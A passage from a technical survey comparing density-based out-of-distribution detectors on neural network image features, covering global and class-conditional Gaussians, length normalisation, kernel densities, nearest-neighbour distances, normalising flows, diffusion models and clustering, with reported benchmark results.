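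They conclude that estimation error makes the distance ineffective for near-OOD inputs, but judging from their own numbers, the main cause is probably ordinary variation added up over 2,000 directions, which more training data cannot remove. In one test, they shifted the OOD points by 8 standard deviations in total. A statistic comparing OOD and normal scores rose from 39 with 5,000 training points to 154 with 50,000, but they also increased the number of test points, and the statistic grows with the square root of that number. Correcting for this, and treating the scores as normally distributed, gives AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75, while a perfectly known covariance would give only 0.76. The shift adds 64 to the squared distance, which already has a standard deviation of about 63 among normal inputs.

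The same simulation also illustrates that a full covariance can detect differences in how features correlate. When Maciejewski and colleagues correlated 1,000 of the normal features with each other but left the OOD features uncorrelated, detection became almost perfect, even though each feature had the same variance in both groups.

A few unusual training inputs can also distort the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) argues that outlying features stretch it in their direction, which makes some OOD inputs appear closer to the training data. A robust estimator could reduce this distortion by giving outliers less influence. However, in a simulation without outliers, the robust estimator that Maciejewski and colleagues tried widened the gap between training and test scores, and they advise against it in high dimensions.

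They compared several class-conditional distances on real features from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test distances, measured by a t-statistic, averaged 40.1 when each class had its own covariance and 8.8 when all classes shared one. Euclidean distance had a gap of 8.9. A global covariance uses the same 50,000 images as the shared one, so it should be about as stable. That stability disappears with a small training set, such as the 1,250 rock photographs used by Yang and colleagues.

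But a stable covariance did not guarantee good detection. On the near-OOD pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the shared-covariance distance had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.874 for the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. The shared-covariance distance did better when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the OOD inputs were house numbers, 0.818 to the Euclidean distance's 0.752. These comparisons did not include the global Gaussian, but they are a reason to try the Euclidean distance as a baseline.

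### Kamoi and Kobayashi's comparison

Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed the global score in 2020 while trying to explain why the class-conditional detector works. That detector assumes that all classes have the same covariance, which is implausible for classifier features. In a network with two final features, trained on handwritten digits, the classes spread out from the centre like spokes, so no single ellipse fits them all. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the detector succeeds because a larger network has many other directions in which the training features hardly vary.

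To test this, they split the squared distance into contributions from each principal component, numbered from largest to smallest variance. The network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features from its final layer, and the OOD inputs were street-view house numbers. They did not tune these scores on OOD data.

| Score | Components | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | All 512 | 0.9392 |
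| Class-conditional | 10–512 | 0.9405 |
| Class-conditional | 1–9 | 0.8809 |
| Global Gaussian | All 512 | 0.9392 |
| Global Gaussian | 10–512 | 0.9394 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | All 512 | 0.8933 |

The first nine components explain about 70% of the variance, but leaving them out did no harm. Components 10–512 were sufficient for detection although they support only 20.5% classification accuracy. (The accuracy refers to components of the total covariance, which the global score uses. For the class-conditional score, Kamoi and Kobayashi first subtracted the nearest class mean, so its components are not exactly the same directions.)

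These results fit the earlier derivation, in which dropping the labels of ten classes changes the score in at most nine directions. The first nine components contain nearly all the differences between class means, so the two scores are nearly identical in the other 503 components. Images of house numbers evidently deviate enough in those 503 components to be detectable.

In a larger comparison, Kamoi and Kobayashi added the input perturbation and the weighted sum of layers from Lee and colleagues, and tuned both on examples from the OOD dataset under test. They trained a ResNet and a DenseNet on each of three datasets and tested each network on three OOD datasets. The AUROCs of the two scores never differed by more than 0.008.

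### Where the two scores diverge

The differences were larger for adversarial examples and for detectors tuned on one OOD dataset and tested on another. In the table, LSUN contains photographs of scenes and TinyImageNet contains small photographs of objects.

| Network | Inputs to detect | Tuned on | Class-conditional | Global Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | DeepFool examples | DeepFool examples | 0.853 | 0.735 |
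| CIFAR-100 ResNet | LSUN | House numbers | 0.434 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | LSUN | TinyImageNet | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | House numbers | LSUN | 0.979 | 0.788 |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's prediction. The altered image probably lies near the boundary between two classes, where the global Gaussian should do badly, as at the midpoint in the two-class example. The number of classes may also matter, since the labels can affect 99 directions when there are 100 classes. On DeepFool examples, the two scores were almost equal for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, at 0.914 and 0.910. But they were also close for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, at 0.776 and 0.769, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation.

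The class-conditional score's below-chance result on LSUN after tuning on house numbers is better read as a failure of tuning than as a clear win for the global Gaussian. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the same detectors on TinyImageNet instead, both reached an AUROC above 0.98 on LSUN. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet in the last row, tuning on a different dataset hurt the global score far more than the class-conditional one. The choice of tuning data mattered more here than the choice of density, and neither score was consistently more robust to it.

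The comparison also used only encoders trained as classifiers with labels, so the results may not carry over to other encoders. Most of the OOD datasets were far from the training data, and the study did not test the difficult pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it gives little evidence about near-OOD inputs.

### Whether to keep the low-variance directions

*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of data. It fitted one Gaussian to ImageNet classifiers' features of normal images and used it to detect anomalous ones. The components with little variance among normal images were crucial for detection, and a Gaussian fitted to only the most relevant components performed about as well as the full one. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet's labels, which did not describe the images under test.

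*SubspaceAD* (2026) takes this idea further. It finds the directions that contain most of the variance of normal image patches, discards them, and scores a patch by the squared length of what remains:

$$\lVert (z-\mu_0)-CC^{\top}(z-\mu_0)\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the discarded directions. This amounts to assuming the same small variance in all the remaining directions, so the score never divides by a badly estimated eigenvalue. It also needs no labels. The price is that it can't detect an input that is extreme only in a high-variance direction.

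*ReMaD* (2026) recommends the opposite. It keeps the leading directions, up to 95% of the variance, and removes the rest, which it treats as noise that the Mahalanobis distance would magnify. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, such a rule could remove many of the directions that detected house numbers.

Either kind of method can work better, depending on the encoder. Janiak and colleagues tested subsets of directions on ImageNet models and found that some models came close to their best FPR95 with a few leading directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer did best using mainly the low-variance directions. A large average difference between OOD and normal inputs along many directions did not ensure a low FPR95.

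In-distribution data can show which fitted variances are unreliable, but not which directions a future OOD input will deviate in. If held-out inputs vary much more along a direction than the training inputs did, the fitted variance there is too small, and that direction needs more shrinkage or should be left out. If the two variances agree, there is little reason to call the direction noise.

### Feature length

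A Gaussian can fit the features poorly, even with plenty of data, if the feature vectors vary too much in length. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian usually have similar lengths, because many small variations average out. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) show that the features of many ImageNet models don't follow this pattern. For a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, than they would under the fitted Gaussians. Inputs with short feature vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not they were OOD, so the detector missed many OOD inputs.

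This also explains some failures on artificial images. A plain black image causes little activation, so its feature vector is short and can look normal. On 17 simple test sets of noise and similar images, the class-conditional detector accepted at least 10% of the OOD images in 10 sets with SwinV2 and in 14 with a transformer based on CLIP, an image encoder trained with text. After Müller and Hein divided every feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring, the detector accepted fewer than 10% on every set with both models.

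Normalisation also helped with natural images. It lowered the SwinV2 model's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs checked to exclude ImageNet's classes. Across 44 models and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation. The transformers' feature lengths already roughly matched a Gaussian model's predictions, so normalisation had little to correct.

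All these results come from the class-conditional score. Normalisation helps partly by making the class covariances more alike, which is irrelevant to a detector that fits one covariance to all features. But short vectors could be just as serious a problem for the global Gaussian. If the overall mean is at the origin, halving a feature vector's length divides its global score by four. If the mean is far from the origin, as it can be when all activations are positive, a very short vector is unusual and may get a high score.

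Müller and Hein tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which includes the global score. Normalisation lowered its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%, but this does not show that the global score improved, since the change could come from the class-conditional part. Normalising takes little compute and is worth trying with a global Gaussian, but its benefit there is unproven. It also discards any information in the length of the feature vector, so an OOD input whose features differ from those of normal inputs only in length becomes undetectable.

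### Feature geometry and partial normalisation

Janiak and colleagues treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They divide each feature vector by a power of its length,

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}},$$

so that $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives all of them length 1. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them, and negative values exaggerate them. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and OOD datasets, so no fixed value suited them all.

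To choose $\beta$ without OOD data, they use two properties of the training features. One is the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions the data occupy around a typical point, estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. The other is how steeply the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest, measured as the slope of their logarithms. Across models, the Mahalanobis scores tended to detect OOD data better when the product of the two was lower.

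The rule for choosing $\beta$ is to compute the product for a range of values and pick the most pronounced peak or trough, which in most models is a peak. The rule therefore usually selects a high product within one model, even though a low product indicates a good model when models are compared. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across models need not hold within a single one. They offer an explanation based on how much the scores of normal inputs vary, but the formula they derive from it tracks that variation only moderately well, with a median rank correlation of 0.54 and large differences between models.

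Averaged over twelve models, the class-conditional score's FPR95 fell only slightly, from 37.2% with the original features to 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the selected $\beta$. Janiak and colleagues report these rates for the class-conditional and relative scores, but not for the global Gaussian.

Their selection rule also needs class labels, because it uses the within-class variances. A user without labels could compute the slope from the total covariance instead. This may be worth trying, because the global score's success correlated mainly with the total and between-class covariances. But the total covariance combines the spread within classes with the distances between them, so a steep slope could result from tight classes or merely from classes that lie far apart.

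## Fitting a more flexible marginal density

The global Gaussian scores the midpoint between two classes as normal because it has one peak where the data have two. A density with several peaks can score that point correctly without knowing which class each peak belongs to. One old way to obtain such a density is kernel density estimation, which centres a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps. Up to a constant factor,

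$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{h^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. The estimate follows whatever shape the data have, and it works well with thousands of points in one or two dimensions.

With hundreds of features, a new input has no close neighbours to average over. For example, if there are 512 independent features of variance 1 and 50,000 training inputs, a new normal input lies about 32 from a typical training input and about 28.5 from the nearest one. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem milder, but the bandwidth $h$ is still awkward to choose. If $h$ is very small, the bump of the nearest training input outweighs all the others, so the density ranks inputs by the distance to their nearest neighbour. If $h$ is very large, the density has a single peak again and ranks inputs by their Euclidean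 distance from the overall mean.

### One density per channel

In 2020, Erdil and colleagues got around the problem by never estimating a density in more than one dimension. Their detector pools the feature maps of every layer and fits a separate kernel density to each channel. If $z_{lc}(x)$ is the pooled value of channel $c$ in layer $l$ for input $x$, the per-channel density is

$$\hat p_{lc}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z_{lc}(x)-z_{lc}(x_i))^2}{\sigma_{lc}^2}\right),$$

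computed from a random subset of 5,000 training images. The bandwidth $\sigma_{lc}$ comes from nearest-neighbour distances: it is the $k$-th smallest distance between training values in that channel. The value of $k$ is one of seven candidates between 1 and 50, whichever gives the largest difference in density between held-out training images and perturbed copies of them.

The final score is a weighted sum over all channels of all layers,

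$$M(x)=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\alpha_{lc}\,\hat p_{lc}(x),$$

where a higher value means a more normal input. A logistic regression learns the weights $\alpha_{lc}$ by telling training images apart from adversarially perturbed copies, which stand in for OOD data. Each copy is

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss the network was trained on, $y$ is the label of $x$, and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the perturbation. The method therefore does use labels, namely those of the task itself: a class for a classifier, a reference mask for a segmentation network. It works without a class for each input, but somebody with only a finished network and unlabelled images could not follow the recipe as it stands.

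Dependence between channels enters only through the weights, which limits what the method can detect. Suppose the two classes of the earlier example have their means at $(3,3)$ and $(-3,-3)$. At $(3,-3)$ each channel has a value that is common in training, so no choice of weights can make the input look abnormal. The global Gaussian gives this point a squared distance of 18, because the two channels never differ this much in the training data. The reverse happens at the midpoint $(0,0)$, where the density of each channel is about 2% of its peak but the global Gaussian gives a score of 0.

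The weighted sum is also not a joint density. If the channels were independent, the right way to combine them would be to sum the logarithms, and one impossible value would be enough to flag an input. In $M(x)$, a channel with a positive weight can lower the score by at most that weight, however extreme its value.

### Results on brain scans

The method's main attraction is that it works on segmentation networks. Erdil and colleagues trained U-Nets, a standard architecture for medical images, to label brain structures in T1-weighted scans. They trained one on 11 patients scanned at Caltech and another on 21 patients from the Human Connectome Project (HCP). The OOD scans came from other sites or had a different contrast.

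| Training scans | OOD scans | AUROC, per-channel densities | AUROC, best baseline | FPR95, per-channel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, T1 | Stanford, T1 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 44.3% |
| Caltech, T1 | HCP, T1 | 0.940 | 0.758 | 42.9% |
| Caltech, T1 | HCP, T2 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 40.3% |
| HCP, T1 | Stanford, T1 | 0.904 | 0.844 | 44.8% |
| HCP, T1 | Caltech, T1 | 0.968 | 0.872 | 11.7% |
| HCP, T1 | HCP, T2 | 0.956 | 0.734 | 18.8% |

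The per-channel densities had the highest AUROC on all six pairs, but the five baselines were weak. The network's average class probability fell below chance on all three Caltech pairs because the network was more confident on the OOD scans. A kernel density on the raw images came second on the Caltech pairs but scored only between 0.17 and 0.62 on the HCP pairs. The other three baselines used auxiliary networks that predict how far an image has been rotated, reconstruct it, or do both. These networks performed too well on OOD scans to be of much use. The rotation network, for instance, was right about 75% of the time on both normal and OOD scans.

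No baseline was a global Gaussian on the U-Net's own features, so the experiment does not show whether the more elaborate density was necessary. The error rates are also high for practical use. At the usual threshold, the Caltech detector accepted 40% of the T2-weighted images, which look obviously different to a person. A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images is also a rough estimate, because each dataset had test scans from only 21 patients.

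### Flexible densities or learned weights

Erdil and colleagues also tested design choices in their method, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They compared one density per layer with one per channel, and kernel densities with Gaussians. The layer-wise Gaussian is the class-conditional detector of Lee and colleagues. The numbers are FPR95 in percent. iSUN is another collection of scene photographs.

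| OOD dataset | Class-conditional Gaussian, per layer | Kernel density, per layer | Gaussian, per channel | Kernel density, per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 15.5 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 24.3 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| LSUN | 28.7 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| iSUN | 29.5 | 33.5 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

Using a more flexible density accounts for little of the reduction in FPR95. Averaged over the four datasets, going from a class-conditional Gaussian per layer to a Gaussian per channel cut the FPR95 from 24.5% to 9.6%. Replacing the per-channel Gaussians with kernel densities lowered it only to 8.7%, and raised it on house numbers. For whole layers, kernel densities did worse than Gaussians on three of the four datasets.

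The experiment does not separate two possible causes of the remaining difference. One-dimensional densities are easier to estimate, and the logistic regression has a weight for every channel instead of one for every layer. Results at different perturbation strengths are good evidence that the weights matter a lot. With TinyImageNet as the OOD data, the full method had an FPR95 of 7.6% at a strength of 1, 52.0% at 0.01 and 31.1% at 5. The network and the training images are the same in all three cases, and the perturbed images affect the score only through the weights and the choice of $k$.

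Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) report a result consistent with this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fitted a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance to the last-layer features of a CIFAR-100 ResNet, which is equivalent to summing the log densities of per-channel Gaussians without learned weights. The AUROC was only 0.705 for near-OOD images and 0.672 for far-OOD images. The comparison is loose because Erdil and colleagues used every layer and different OOD datasets.

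The ease of estimating one-dimensional densities is not a general explanation either. On CIFAR-10, one kernel density per layer beat one per channel on all four datasets. On TinyImageNet, for example, the FPR95 was 5.1% compared with 8.4%. Small differences in these experiments are not very reliable. When Erdil and colleagues increased the number of training images in the kernel densities from 5,000 to 7,000, the FPR95 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 6.5% to 17.2%, although more data should improve the estimate. For CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, it rose from 7.6% to 11.0%, which removes about half of the advantage over per-channel Gaussians.

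### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A simpler flexible density keeps all the features together and drops the bumps. Let $r_k(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest training feature. A ball of that radius contains a fraction $k/N$ of the training data, so dividing by the volume of the ball gives a density estimate:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{N\,V_d\,r_k(z)^d},\qquad -\log\hat p(z)=d\,\log r_k(z)+\text{constant},$$

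where $V_d$ is the volume of a unit ball in $d$ dimensions. Ranking inputs by $r_k$ is therefore the same as ranking them by this estimate. The method requires no labels, no covariance to invert and no training.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that nearest-neighbour distance works on classifier features if every feature vector is first divided by its length. On an ImageNet network, this normalisation alone lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. In-distribution features tend to be longer than OOD ones, so without normalisation they lie farther from each other, which makes in-distribution inputs look isolated.

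With normalisation, the neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29.2% for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 37.9% for the class-conditional Mahalanobis detector. However, the Mahalanobis detector was far better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and far worse on LSUN (67.7% against 18.5%). For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the averages were 54.7% for the neighbour distance and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. Length normalisation may explain some of that gap, because the original Mahalanobis detector does not use it and Müller and Hein found that it helps that detector on most ImageNet models.

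Sun and colleagues also tested other label-free detectors on a CIFAR-10 network trained to pull images of the same class together. A detector based on principal components, the closest in that comparison to a global Gaussian, reached an AUROC of 0.831, while the neighbour distance reached 0.979. This fits the earlier derivation, since a single-peaked model should do worst on tight, well-separated clusters, but the encoder's training relied heavily on labels.

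The choice of $k$ matters because if a cluster has fewer than $k$ training inputs, the $k$-th neighbour of an ordinary member lies in another cluster, and the detector flags that member. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet, which has roughly 1,000 images per class. Without labels, a user does not know the size of the smallest cluster.

The other drawback is storage. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out that the stored features cannot be reduced to a summary of fixed size, and that the detector usually has to maintain a search index over them. The features of 1.3 million ImageNet images, with 2,048 per image, take up about 10 gigabytes, while a covariance matrix takes 17 megabytes. Sampling greatly reduces the storage needed. With a random 1% of the training images and $k$ reduced to 10, the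 ResNet-50 detector had an FPR95 of 54.3%, as good as with the full set.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow learns a density instead of storing the data. It is a neural network $f_\theta$ that maps features to vectors of the same size and can be run backwards. Training adjusts it so that the training features, once mapped, look like draws from a standard Gaussian $q$. The density of the original features follows from the change-of-variables formula:

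$$\log p(z)=\log q\big(f_\theta(z)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_\theta(z)}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The first term measures how ordinary the mapped vector is, and the second corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around $z$. The determinant would be expensive to compute for an arbitrary network, so flows use special layers. In the type that Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use, each layer splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs

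$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2\odot\exp\big(s(x_1)\big)+t(x_1),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer is easy to invert because $x_1$ passes through unchanged, and its log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s(x_1)$. Many such layers in a row, with different splits, can bend a Gaussian into several clusters. They cannot quite tear it apart, since the map is continuous, so thin bridges of density remain between the clusters.

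*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) fits such flows to the last-layer features of trained classifiers, again after dividing each vector by its length. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the flow detected photographs of textures with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.904 for ReAct, a method that clips large activations and then scores the classifier's output. ReAct did better on plants and animals, with 0.964 to the flow's 0.818, and led by about 0.16 and 0.19 on two scene datasets. With a Swin transformer, the flow was ahead on textures and roughly level on the other three datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the flow reached 0.961 on house numbers but only 0.859 on CIFAR-100, the same as the classifier's maximum class probability. The flow's clearest gains were on the datasets that Cook and colleagues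 class as far-OOD.

They train the flow for only one epoch, or one pass through the data, because longer training makes detection worse. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.961 after the first epoch and 0.844 after a thousand. Some of the decline is ordinary overfitting, since the training and validation scores diverge. But the AUROC peaks long before the validation loss begins to rise, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would be too late. Over the same period, the flow also assigns increasing density to the house numbers, which are not in its training data.

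The best point to stop training varied with the OOD dataset, the flow and the encoder. Cook and colleagues stopped after one epoch in every case, which is a reasonable compromise, but they discovered the problem by measuring AUROC on OOD data. A user without OOD data cannot check whether one epoch suits a new encoder.

Performance also depends a good deal on the encoder. Cook and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment on textures with 80 classifiers and found that the AUROC was higher when the class clusters were tighter (correlation 0.72). So although this density can be fitted without labels, it works best on features from an encoder trained with labels.

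### Whether a better fit means better detection

Other work has instead found, as one would expect, that detection improves as the density estimate improves. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) estimated feature densities with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Running this process backwards turns a feature vector into Gaussian noise, and tracking the change in volume along the way gives the vector's density, much as in a flow. Ding and colleagues trained many such models on features from the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, with random depths, learning rates and numbers of epochs. The models that fitted held-out features better also detected OOD images better.

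Järve and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one of their examples, a diffusion model's likelihood could not separate OOD from normal images after 59 epochs but could after 2,000.

Length normalisation may partly explain why the density of the house numbers rose during training. Normalised features all lie on the surface of a sphere. That surface has no volume, so a flow can keep raising the likelihood by concentrating its density there. OOD features lie on the same surface, so their density rises equally. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Järve and colleagues instead rescaled each feature to zero mean and unit variance, which lets the lengths vary.

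There is also a more basic reason not to expect a better density fit to always improve detection. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their OOD density to their in-distribution density. Järve and colleagues show that low in-distribution density gives the same ranking if OOD features are spread uniformly over the feature space. Real OOD features are not spread uniformly, and when they cluster near the training data, a more accurate density may not rank them any better.

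The same paper compares several densities on the same kind of ResNet-18 features. The numbers are AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Density | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| Diffusion model | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
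| Gaussian, diagonal covariance | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Kernel density, all features together | 0.596 / 0.608 | 0.553 / 0.553 | 0.507 / 0.508 |

The kernel density is close to chance, as the argument about high dimensions would suggest. But the nearest-neighbour score faces the same dimensions and does best in every column. Both depend on distances to training features, so bandwidth and scaling are probably more to blame than dimension alone. The diffusion model took more than three hours to train for CIFAR and about 19 hours for ImageNet-200, where a diagonal Gaussian that takes under a minute to fit beat it. (Gaussian mixtures found by clustering did worse than the diagonal Gaussian in five of the six columns.)

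### What labels add to a flexible density

If dropping labels hurts detection mainly because the density has a single peak, labels should add little once the density can have many peaks. Järve and colleagues tested this by giving their diffusion model the class as an extra input. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this changed the AUROC of the likelihood by at most about 0.001. On ImageNet-200, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.03, but the model fitted that dataset badly with or without classes.

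Ding and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit from using class-conditional densities. Their version evaluates the density of an input's features given the class that the network predicts, so it can also detect a mismatch between the features and the prediction. Averaged over four OOD datasets, it reduced FPR95 from 22.8% to 17.1% for a vision transformer trained as an ImageNet classifier, but only from 66.8% to 66.2% for a ResNet-50. Both results are consistent with the earlier derivation. The loss from using the marginal density instead was small compared with the effect of the encoder, which changed FPR95 by more than 40 percentage points.

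### Comparisons on the same features

The ranking of the label-free densities also changes with the encoder. The next table gives average FPR95 in percent from Ding and colleagues, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The "residual" score, much like SubspaceAD, uses only the low-variance directions. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion model |
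|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, classifier | 39.2 | 31.2 | 22.8 |
| Swin transformer, classifier | 38.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50, classifier | 48.3 | 59.3 | 66.8 |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | 30.5 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| MAE, self-supervised | 77.4 | 76.7 | 80.2 |

The diffusion model is clearly best in the first row and worst in three of the other four. Ding and colleagues suspect that convolutional features are harder for it because they have more dimensions and are skewed, since these networks set negative activations to zero. The neighbour distance had a small advantage because they picked the best of ten values of $k$ for it, which requires calibration data.

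Keser and colleagues found the same dependence on the encoder in street scenes. They fitted densities to features of ordinary driving images and tested them on images with unusual objects. With features from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, a flow had an FPR95 of 2% on artificially inserted objects, compared with 58% for a Gaussian mixture and 82% for similarity to the mean feature vector. With features from a large CLIP model and real objects on the road, the flow was worst at 37%, the mixture had 23%, and similarity to the mean had 27%. With one version of DINOv2, similarity to the mean was best on the same real objects.

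Few studies compare a full global Gaussian with a more flexible density on the same features. Barkley and colleagues do so with ReSCOPED, their own local label-free score. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) compares a regularised global Gaussian with nearest neighbours for detecting anomalies in surveillance video. When the normal and test footage came from the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.707 for nearest neighbours and 0.704 for the Gaussian. When they came from different datasets, it was 0.505 and 0.497. The more flexible density gained less than 0.01 in either case, and neither density could make up for features that mostly encode the particular scene.

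*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol et al., 2026) instead uses features that a single Gaussian can fit. It fits a regularised global Gaussian to the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, which have a single-peaked distribution over the training data, and adds a nearest-neighbour score computed from the last layer. For CIFAR-10, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.911 on near-OOD images and 0.946 on far-OOD images, slightly above the 0.906 and 0.930 of the nearest-neighbour score alone. For CIFAR-100, it was slightly below the nearest-neighbour score on near-OOD images. Because the two parts use different features, the gain is weak evidence about which density is better. The published algorithm also discards training images that the network misclassifies, so it is not entirely label-free.

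Using several encoders can help more than refining the density fitted to one encoder's features. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) trained the same kind of diffusion model on features from three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The AUROCs vary widely with the type of shift.

| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 |
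|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 features hardly change when an image is corrupted, so even an excellent density model of them would miss most corrupted images. To combine the encoders, Bhuyan converts each density into the share of normal validation images that score lower, and takes the smallest share. An input with an unusually low density under one encoder is flagged regardless of its density under the others. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every type of shift tested, without the perturbed images and learned weights that Erdil and colleagues needed.

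Using several encoders creates more chances for a false alarm. If three encoders gave independent scores, each would need a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 1.7% to keep the overall rate at 5%. The combined detector can therefore be less sensitive to a given shift than the best single encoder for that shift, but you don't need to know in advance which encoder is best.

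## Replacing labels with clusters or a background density

If labels mainly help a density locate the clumps of training data, a clustering algorithm may find those clumps without labels. The class-conditional detector can then treat each cluster as a class. Another approach fits a background density to broad or pooled data and subtracts it from the original density, so that whatever all inputs have in common cancels out.

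### Clusters as pseudo-classes

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) clusters features from a self-supervised encoder, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image. The detector has four steps.

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length.
2. Run k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle.
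3. Compute the mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$ of each cluster.
4. Score a new input by its distance to the nearest cluster, $\min_m\,(z-\mu_m)^{\top}\Sigma_m^{-1}(z-\mu_m)$.

A Gaussian mixture applies the same idea with soft cluster assignments. It models the marginal density as a weighted sum of Gaussians. Fitting alternates between estimating the probability that each input belongs to each cluster and using those probabilities to update the clusters.

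When each cluster has its own covariance, the nearest-cluster score omits the log-determinant of $\Sigma_m$, which a true density includes. This term makes loose clusters less dense than tight ones, so without it the score treats inputs over a wide region around a loose cluster as in-distribution. Including the term makes ordinary members of loose clusters look more anomalous than members of tight ones. A shared covariance avoids this problem because the term is the same for every cluster.

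Class labels do not always give the best grouping. When Sehwag and colleagues trained the encoder with labels, they still got better detection from clusters than from the labelled classes. But clustering can also worsen detection, as it mostly did in the comparison by Järve and colleagues.

### Choosing the number of clusters

With too few clusters, one Gaussian covers several classes, and points in the gap between them are again scored as normal. Too many clusters leave too little data to estimate each covariance. The formula for held-out scores from the global Gaussian gives the following averages for 50,000 training images, 512 features and clusters of equal size.

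| Clusters | Images per cluster | Average training score | Expected average for new normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 512 | 570 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 512 | 688 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 512 | 1,049 |
| 100 | 500 | – | – |

With 100 clusters, the covariances have no inverse. Shrinkage helps. Sharing one covariance across all clusters removes most of the problem, but requires assuming that the clusters have the same shape.

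One way to choose the number of components without labels or OOD data is to fit mixtures of several sizes and keep the one that gives held-out training features the highest density. This guards against overfitting, but the mixture that fits best does not always detect OOD inputs best.

A Dirichlet process mixture does not fix the number of clusters in advance. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) describes how a new point joins an existing cluster with a weight proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with a weight $\alpha$. The user has to set $\alpha$ instead of the number of clusters.

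### Clusters that cut across classes

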